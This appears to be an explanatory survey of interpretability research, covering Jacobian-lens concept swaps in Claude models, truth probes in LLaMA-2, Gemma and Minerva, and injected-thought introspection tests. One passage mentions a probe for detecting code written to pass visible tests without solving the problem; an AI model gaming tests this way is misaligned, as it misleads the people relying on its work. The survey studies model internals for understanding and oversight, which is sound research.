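The J-lens is built from causal effects, but its output for a particular prompt is only a readout. It uses the same matrix J_ℓ for every prompt, so the calculation doesn't include what the later layers do with an activation in that prompt.

Suppose that the prompt asks for the language in only one of ten contexts. Adding one unit of "Spanish" to an activation raises the score of the word "Spanish" by 10 in that context and has no effect in the other nine, so the average effect is 1. The lens applies this average everywhere, which makes "Spanish" look equally strong in all ten contexts, although it affects the score in only one.

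Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts to isolate a model's general disposition to say a word. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes that disposition with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept. Because they average, they need an intervention to find out whether the concept affects the answer to a given prompt.

A later mathematical analysis brings the lens closer still to ordinary observation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the present and future final activations as a function f of the middle activation h. If the values of h follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then:

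average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. For example, let h be a single number with an average of 1, and let f(h) = h². The derivative is 2h, which averages 2, and the best-fitting straight line also has a slope of 2. In this ideal case, a researcher could compute the lens from recorded activations alone, without causal information.

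Real activations are not Gaussian, and a linear map can't follow a curved function exactly. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, and found that both shrink towards the final layers. Larger errors in the early layers could explain the noise there in Sonnet 4.5. Another possibility is that those layers contain little the model could put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

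### Swapping two concepts in an activation

To replace "Spanish" with "French", a researcher first has to work out how much of each an activation contains. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for the two words. The swap is:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying it to h gives c, the amounts of the two directions whose sum is closest to h. The function σ swaps the two amounts.

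Suppose the activation h is (4, 1, 5), the direction for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "French" is (1, 1, 0). The combination of the two directions closest to h is (4, 1, 0), which is three units of "Spanish" and one of "French", so c = (3, 1). Swapping the amounts gives (1, 3), a change of −2 for "Spanish" and +2 for "French". Multiplying this change by V gives (0, 2, 0), and adding that to h gives the new activation, (4, 3, 5).

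The pseudoinverse matters because the directions overlap. The inner product of h is 4 with the Spanish direction and 5 with the French direction, so inner products alone would make the activation look more French than Spanish.

The third number stays at 5 because it lies outside the plane of the two directions. In a real model, the activation has thousands of dimensions outside that plane, and some of them may also carry information about Spanish. The swap changes only the representation of "Spanish" that the J-lens finds.

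### One passage and four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues used short prose passages whose language was evident but never named. They set the model four kinds of task about each passage and made the swap at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
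| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The author question belongs to a group of questions that require the model to work something out from the language. The model's answers to the others changed in the same way. Its word for "hello" went from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro went from the peseta to the franc.

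Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four tasks. After the swap, the model's answers followed the new language on essentially every trial when the task was to name the language or an author, but its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The concept of "Spanish" that the lens displays is therefore an engine concept in the first two tasks and a dashboard concept in the other two, a difference that the readout does not show.

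This null result is more convincing than the one Walsh and Barkett obtained with Gemma, where the steering may have been too weak to have an effect. In Sonnet 4.5, the same swap reverses the answer whenever the question is about the language, so weak steering is unlikely to explain why the continuation doesn't change.

The model continues a Spanish passage in Spanish, so it must use some information about the passage's language to write the continuation. That information could lie in the part of the activation that the swap does not change, or at the tokens of the passage, where Gurnee and colleagues did not intervene. *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, one for routine language processing and one for report and reasoning, and the swap disrupts only the second.

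The detection task is weaker evidence than the continuation. The foreign sentence and its neighbours are both in the passage, so the model could detect the mismatch there and pass on only the result. Changing "Spanish" at the question would then come too late to affect the answer. Eight passages are also a small sample, although the difference between nearly every trial and hardly any is too large to be explained by the choice of passages.

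### Naming France and avoiding France

In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the same concept has different effects depending on the task and the layer. They wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. They kept 63 items on which the model normally did both tasks correctly.

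The model could still name the implied concept after its J-lens direction was ablated in layers 38 to 54. But when the model was supposed to avoid the concept, the ablation made it about five times as likely to name it. Ablating the direction for a different concept from the same category equally strongly raised this probability only slightly. In those layers, "France" is therefore an engine concept when the task is to avoid France and a dashboard concept when the task is to name it.

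Ablating the same concept in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. These late layers seem to represent that the model is about to say the word. A researcher who tested only the naming question in the earlier layers would conclude that "France" had no effect there and miss its role in keeping the word out of an answer.

### Line lengths that the lens does not show

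Information can also affect an answer without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model text broken into lines of a fixed width and asked it, in separate tasks, to continue the text, state how many characters a line contained, and give the first letter of that number.

For one passage with lines of 46 characters, the model's continuation broke at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. For the first-letter question, the model answered "F", for "forty-six", and the lens showed numbers at even more positions, although the answer contained no number.

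The researchers then changed every count in the forties to the matching value in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65 and the first letter to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. Over eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Its answers to the two questions reliably followed the altered count, but its line breaks did not.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because exchanging the amounts of two numbers changes almost nothing if the activation contains almost none of either. But the model breaks lines correctly even though the J-lens shows no count, so it must track the line's length in some other form. That form is an engine concept that the J-lens misses.

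Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, offer a possible reason. They show that the lens favours directions with coherent effects, meaning they push the output consistently across tokens and contexts. A running character count has a less consistent effect. It makes a line break more likely when the line is nearly full and ordinary words more likely otherwise, and it doesn't generally make the model say "forty-six". Averaging over many contexts could cancel out most of that effect.

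Tense gives a similar result. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a passage about past events, it chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they instead asked it when the events took place, "past" appeared in the readout at several positions in the same passage.

The opposite mismatch occurred when researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the reading from a probe for real Python code hardly changed once they had removed the part of the probe that the lens could read. In four experiments of this kind, each with 24 examples, the instruction changed such readings by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property changed them by three to six. So "Python" in the J-lens may mean that the code is Python or only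 that someone told the model to imagine it.

### Changing a step on the way to an answer

The lens also shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

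They then tested 50 questions that require two facts in sequence, replacing the original concept with a random one from the same category. The swap made the model's first-choice answer fit the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in the Claude family, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

The swap could have worked without any intermediate step. If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", then swapping the animals also swaps part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "spider" for "ant", and separately "8" for "6", at different depths of the network. If the animal swap worked only because it also swapped part of the answer, both swaps should begin to work at the same depth.

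In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. This is consistent with the model finding the animal first and the number of legs later. At the earlier depth, swapping "8" and "6" does little because the model hasn't yet computed either number, but swapping the animals changes the number it computes later.

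A median doesn't show what happens on every prompt. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general notion of Frenchness with the notion of a capital city and get "Paris" without identifying the country as France. Swapping the country and swapping the capital would then work about equally well at the same depth. Researchers outside Anthropic found this pattern on some prompts when they reproduced the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. For those prompts, the control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

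Other examples are harder to explain by overlap. In one, the prompt gives Sonnet 4.5 a record of choices between A and B that ends in A, and states whether the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model has to reply with one letter, either repeating the last choice or switching. The lens shows "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and exchanging the two strategies changes the answer from A to B or from B to A. There is no obvious reason for the direction for "repeat" to contain the letter A.

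In another example, the model completes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". It normally writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appears in the lens before the second line begins. Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light", so the swap changes the word before the planned rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

These results extend beyond one model and one set of prompts. The Qwen 3.6 27B replication averaged over only 25 prompts and found broadly similar behaviour. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the 1,000-prompt method to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The standard lens failed as a readout in these models, but with a different target layer, interventions altered the models' answers as predicted.

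### The small part of an activation that changes the answer

Only a small part of what a probe finds may affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of non-negative multiples of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match such a sum can give, and the rest lies outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

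To test which part matters, they built probes for the unspoken steps in 90 two-fact questions without using the J-lens. For "China", they averaged the activations from various prompts that imply China and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They divided each probe into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a part outside it. Then they repeated the swaps with each part:

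| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60 |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61 |
| The part of the probe outside the J-space | 28 |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6 |

In the last row, they kept the concept's J-space values as they were in an unaltered run. This removed most of the outside part's effect. Apparently, later layers had been using the outside part to write the new concept back into the J-space, and this changed the answer.

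A probe can thus detect "China" mostly through variation that has little direct effect on the answer to a two-fact question. But the outside part may still matter for other tasks. The results for the Spanish passage and the line breaks suggest that some routine processing depends on information in that part.

To remove the J-space altogether, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-fact questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It also kept more of its ability to solve school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some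 of what it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

The J-space does not seem to record everything needed for reasoning. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reproduced the basic J-lens results on three models, then trained probes to recover which concept filled which role, such as who chased whom. The probes did no better on the J-space than on an equally large random part of the activation. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 12B, they scored 0.323 and 0.322 respectively. A readout with "dog", "cat" and "chase" may therefore not show which animal chased the other.

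### Failed swaps

If a concept is available for many purposes, a single swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They then ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each category.

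The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it did so in 42 of the 48 trials with countries, none of the 48 with number words, and 34 of the 96 with months and animals.

The model clearly used the number in the prompt, because it usually still gave the right answer for the original number. A researcher who relied only on the failed swaps would mistake an engine concept for a dashboard concept. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was already weak in the lens, and number words were the weakest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of them doesn't align with the directions for number words. Swapping counts in the line-length experiment reliably changed the answer, so this isn't a general problem with numbers.

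Part of the difficulty is that the J-lens has one direction for each token, and many concepts take several tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and composers' names are also split into fragments. Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for whole words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with this lens changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not. J-lens swaps were much less successful for longer words, while swaps with the whole-word lens worked about as well as they did for short ones.

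Even for a single-token word, the J-lens direction only approximates the direction the model uses, and interventions can magnify the difference. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0) and the lens gives (0.8, 0.6). Ablating the lens direction from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.36, −0.48), so about a third of the concept remains and an unrelated component has been added. Doubling the strength gives (−0.28, −0.96), which makes the concept's component negative and the unrelated one twice as large. Successes that appear only at double strength are therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally works than the original 76.

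A better average may reduce this error. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average Jacobian, and rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from the strongest 20 per cent of pairs. Intermediate concepts then appeared among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Two-fact questions showed no improvement, with the figure moving from 16.6 to 16.4.

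A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for the opposite of "undue", and the model answers "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changes the answer to "urban" only when the swap is made in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens still shows formatting tokens instead of either word. From layer 21, later tokens already carry information from the word and no longer depend on the position where it appeared.

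For some words, the swap cannot work at any layer. In the same setup, swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never produces "fold". The lens first ranks "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23, after the model has already passed its information to later tokens. By the time the lens detects the concept at that position, the concept there no longer affects the answer, although the model used it earlier.

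*MicroLens* also reports an intervention that doesn't use the lens. In a prompt about the capital of Russia, copying in the whole activation from a matching prompt about Japan changes the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but not from layer 22 onward. Copying the whole activation can therefore show that an answer depends on a position at layers where the J-lens doesn't yet show the word, but it also replaces everything else stored there.

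## Truth probes and the answers models give

The swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 used directions that the J-lens derives from the model's own computation. Studies of truth more often start with a probe, which researchers train only to separate statements labelled true from those labelled false. The direction the probe finds can therefore differ from the one the model uses to answer, even if the probe classifies every statement correctly.

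### A probe that cancels noise

Suppose an activation contains two numbers:

h1 = y + n

h2 = n

Here y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is noise that is unrelated to truth and shared by both numbers. The model answers "true" whenever h1 is above zero, regardless of h2.

The best probe computes h1 − h2. The noise cancels and leaves y, so the probe is always right. It gives h2 as much weight as h1, although h2 alone contains no information about truth and has no effect on the answer.

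The probe's direction, scaled to length one, is (1, −1)/√2. Projecting it out of the activation gives:

new h1 = new h2 = y/2 + n

This only halves the truth signal in h1. For a true statement with n = 0.3, the activation (1.3, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.8), and the model still answers "true". If the noise stays between −0.5 and 0.5, no answer changes. A researcher might then call truth a dashboard concept, although it determines every answer.

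The difference between the class means gives a better direction for this intervention. If the noise averages zero in both groups, the average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), which points along h1 alone. Projecting it out sets h1 to zero, which removes the only information the model uses to answer.

The same direction is worse for reading. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and true and false statements are equally common. The sign of h1 then matches the truth for 84 per cent of statements, while the sign of h1 − h2 matches it for all of them. The model answers from h1, so it also gets 84 per cent right, and the two removals affect it differently:

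| Direction removed | What h1 becomes | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | y + n | 84 |
| The probe's direction | y/2 + n | 69 |
| The difference of means | 0 | 50, by guessing |

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, a decoder often gives weight to sources that carry no relevant signal, simply to cancel correlated noise. A standard correction, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to brain scans, multiplies the decoder's weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

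a = Σw

In the example, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and w is (1, −1). Multiplying Σ by w gives (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes any other difference between the groups. If n were higher for the true statements in the training set, the difference would point partly along h2.

### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

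In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this weakness of logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, and tested whether it matters in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and trained two kinds of probe on the models' activations, one with logistic regression and the other with the difference of means.

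They then applied the probes' directions to statements on another subject, the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activations for false statements gave the same probe output as the average for true statements.

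If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is:

effect = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, raising D for false statements to 0.3 gives an effect of 0.75.

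| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

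The two probes trained on cities classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had a far larger effect on the answers. The noise example shows how this could happen. To make an average false statement score like an average true one on h1 − h2, a researcher adds (1, −1), which raises h1 from −1 only to 0. To do the same with the difference of means, the researcher adds (2, 0), which raises h1 to 1. Each change has the same effect on its own probe's classification, but the first gives the model only half the increase in h1.

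In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods had similar effects when trained on cities. A probe found by logistic regression is therefore not always a poor guide to what a model uses, but a researcher can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it is a poor guide.

The probes trained on likely and unlikely text show the opposite mismatch, in which a direction changes which statements a model labels true without being a direction for truth. This text made no factual claims, and its last token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, particularly where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Yet in the 13B model the difference of means from this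 text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

They also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what follows. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions. If large models learn to represent truth in the same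 way, they may do so because it helps them predict later text, whether or not the current answer depends on it.

### Features that move the probe and features that change the answer

A probe's direction usually combines many smaller ones, and some may affect the model's answer more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They used an existing truth probe, built with a method close to the difference of means. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranked the true one higher 98 per cent of the time.

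They broke the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 SAE features. If feature i has direction d_i and is active with strength f_i, the reading of a probe with weights w is roughly:

w·h ≈ f_1(w·d_1) + f_2(w·d_2) + …

One ranking of the features used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in f_i would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

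The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent for the other list lengths tested. Two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but only weakly. Their Spearman correlation was 0.10, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Groups of the same size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random groups flipped 1 per cent.

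To check that the ablations weren't simply damaging the model, they measured coherence, the share of responses that were still either "True" or "False". It stayed at 100 per cent throughout. Removing the shared features also shortened the activation by only 5.7 per cent and left the next-token probabilities largely intact.

The check shows that the model still produced valid answers, but a model that always answered "False" would also pass it. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arises because Gemma had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but the rate of change also differed: 12 per cent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The shared features may therefore contribute to a general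 tendency to answer "True" as well as to a judgement about the statement.

The paper's title suggests that the probe's direction doesn't affect the answer, but removing the whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. It is an engine concept for some of them. What fails is the attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone. This is clearest when all the groups contain 16 features:

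| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe, given how active they are | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Alignment doesn't depend on how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 that is never active adds nothing to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.2 that is active at a strength of 10 adds 2. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, they found 16 features that flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction.

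Inactivity can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the 16 most aligned features took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, more than twice as much as removing the shared ones, and moved the probe's reading about three times as far, but it flipped half as many answers. Some of these features may be like h2 in the noise example, which affects the probe and not the model, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

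The gap between shared and probe-only features was also smaller when the researchers chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

Any such analysis also depends on the SAE capturing the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a second probe, which detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's signal, so removing SAE features hardly affected the probe. The researchers drew no causal conclusion from this result.

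### False premises in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a probe's direction with the directions for particular words. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained mostly on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts that introduced the same falsehood in different ways.

The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts. In 18 of these, the question merely presupposed it, as in "In which city is the Leaning Tower of Venice?" When a prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model usually corrected it. In 25 of the 29 errors, the J-lens ranked the true word, such as "Pisa", among its top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29.

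For these 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà ablated one direction at every position in layers 19 to 29 and let the model answer again:

| Direction removed | True answer restored | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| The true word | 0 of 25 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 |
| The probe's direction | 0 of 25 | 3 |

Two people judged the responses for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. Removing the false word also made three answers worse. The result for the true word is a useful control because it shows that a disturbance large enough to change 12 responses doesn't by itself restore true answers.

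The directions for words came from the J-lens, but directions from the simpler logit lens worked about as well. By an automatic count, which is less reliable than the human judgements, the logit-lens directions restored the true word in 12 cases and the J-lens directions in 13. Both methods may work mainly by making the model less likely to say the false word, so that it says the true one instead.

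The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about other facts, half with a true premise and half with a false one. Davide and Collovà conclude that it decodes truth with 77 per cent accuracy but has no causal role. However, it reached 77 per cent at layer 10, and they removed the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was only about 61 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the more accurate direction at layer 10, where the model might use it.

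The comparison has another problem, which intervening at layer 10 wouldn't solve. The probe distinguishes prompts with a false premise from those with a true one. If the model uses that distinction to correct its users, removing it should make corrections rarer. In these 25 prompts, the model had already failed to correct the falsehood, so removing even an engine concept would have had no visible effect. Ablating "Venice", by contrast, removes a competing answer. A fairer test of the probe would remove its direction on the 96 prompts where the model answered correctly, or add it on the 25 where it didn't.

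The experiment shows that the false word's direction contributes to the false answer, at least in some prompts where the question presupposes it. It provides little evidence about whether the model uses a general representation of truth.

### Questions about cause and effect

A probe can also seem to find the correct answer in a model that answers incorrectly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer is the one that follows from the prompt.

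They trained linear probes on questions that agree with common sense and applied them to the 80 that don't. The probes were right at least 96.9 per cent of the time in every model. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right between 35 and 52.5 per cent of the time, and larger models did little better. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the direction of causation but fail to express it. Their results could have at least three explanations:

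| Explanation | What happens inside the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows and doesn't say | It works out the answer, but something else determines "Yes" or "No" | The same information determines its answer to a different question |
| The probe does the computing | The activation holds the ingredients, and only the probe combines them | The probe fails when the wording changes |
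| Later layers don't read the information | The model works out the answer but stores it in a form that nothing uses | Changing it affects no answer |

The best evidence that the model has the information comes from changing the question. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8 per cent of the time when Ding and Zhang asked it to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A", written as arrows, but 26.3 per cent of the time when they asked whether one caused the other. This resembles the Spanish passage, where the same concept determined the answers to some questions and not to others.

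But the model may interpret the two questions differently. To choose an arrow, it has to report what the prompt states, while a question about whether smoking prevents cancer could also be about the real world. A stronger test would change the information that the probe reads while the model chooses between the arrows. If the choice changed too, that information would be an engine concept for the arrow question and a dashboard concept for the smoking question.

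The noise example shows how a probe can do computation that the model doesn't. The probe is right about every statement because it subtracts the noise, while the model doesn't subtract it and is right about only 84 per cent. The model never computes a better answer, so it isn't withholding one.

Some of Ding and Zhang's results suggest that their probes do something similar. A probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67 per cent accuracy on other wordings, and in several cases it did no better than guessing. Their training data also paired each question with one that swapped cause and effect, and they acknowledge that the answers were partly confounded with the format of the question, so a probe could score well by recognising the format.

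The evidence on whether later layers use the information is mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang removed the direction that best separated the paired questions. This reduced the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two questions in each pair by 96 per cent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the direction does influence the output. But when they changed the activation's value along that direction, the accuracy of the "Yes" and "No" answers moved by at most 2.5 percentage points.

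That second result is weaker than it looks. Each new value was either the average for one set of questions (those that agree with common sense or those that contradict it) or two standard deviations beyond that average. The model answers "Yes" to some questions in each set and "No" to others, so inserting these values doesn't replace one answer with the other the way swapping "Spanish" for "French" does.

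Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole last-layer activation at the last token with one from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, while activations from randomly chosen questions corrected 13. They take this as evidence that the activation contains enough information to produce the right answer. But only the output step remains after the last layer, so the model would give the other question's answer, which is sometimes also right for the original question. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the original activation contained.

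To address the confound with question format, Ding and Zhang wrote six new sets of 24 questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. Their probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both right on every question. A smaller test of causal wording did show a gap between the probe and the model's answers, about half of which were correct. The gap therefore depends on the kind of question, and in many of the cases where the probe is most trustworthy, the model's answer already matches the probe's result.

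## Injected concepts and misleading causal tests

Some of the null results for truth probes may only mean that the intervention missed a concept the model uses. Interventions can also mislead in the opposite way, when changing an activation changes the answer as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use the concept to produce that answer. This can happen because an intervention may put the model into a state that no prompt would produce, and the later layers still compute an output from that state.

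### Asking a model about an injected thought

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test of whether a model notices changes to its own activations. The researcher first makes a vector for a concept such as "bread" by subtracting the activation for neutral prompts from the activation for a prompt about bread. The researcher then tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. After the model replies "Ok", he asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Meanwhile, he adds the bread vector to the residual stream at one layer.

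Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. They found that when a model answers that it detects a thought about bread, its claim to detect a thought and its naming of bread have different causes, although the injected concept seems to have caused both.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
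| Reported an injection, at the best layer (%) | 53.9 | 31.7 |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer (%) | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" (%) | 74.8 | 21.3 |

The percentages in the first two rows exclude garbled and off-topic replies. Thirty trials without an injection is also a small sample, since a model that makes false reports 5 per cent of the time would still make none in thirty trials about one time in five.

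Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", and their other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the guesses were based on the injected concept, the wrong ones should be near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a default noun. When Lederman and Mahowald simply asked it to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

In another run on Qwen, they stopped steering at the end of the user's turn, so the model wrote its answer without steering. It reported an injection about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the concept had been injected at layer 50 or later. Steering towards "bread" makes the word more likely in almost any text, including an answer about injected thoughts. A correct name given under steering may therefore reflect only this effect, which would explain why correct names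 became rarer when steering stopped before the answer.

The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. With steering at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43, as if the model started from its default and the continued steering sometimes overrode it.

The explanation works less well for earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 40, a range that includes the layer where Qwen reported injections most often, stopping the steering made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the right concept. In those trials, information about the concept must have reached the answer from the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this information can persist without the model recognising it as an injection.

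Some of the "yes" answers are also artefacts. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In one setting where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so the models do seem to detect something, though it may be just a disturbance, regardless of its content.

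### Injecting the concept before the answer

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and had to rule out the same simple push. They injected a concept only while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the user's turn. They also began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it.

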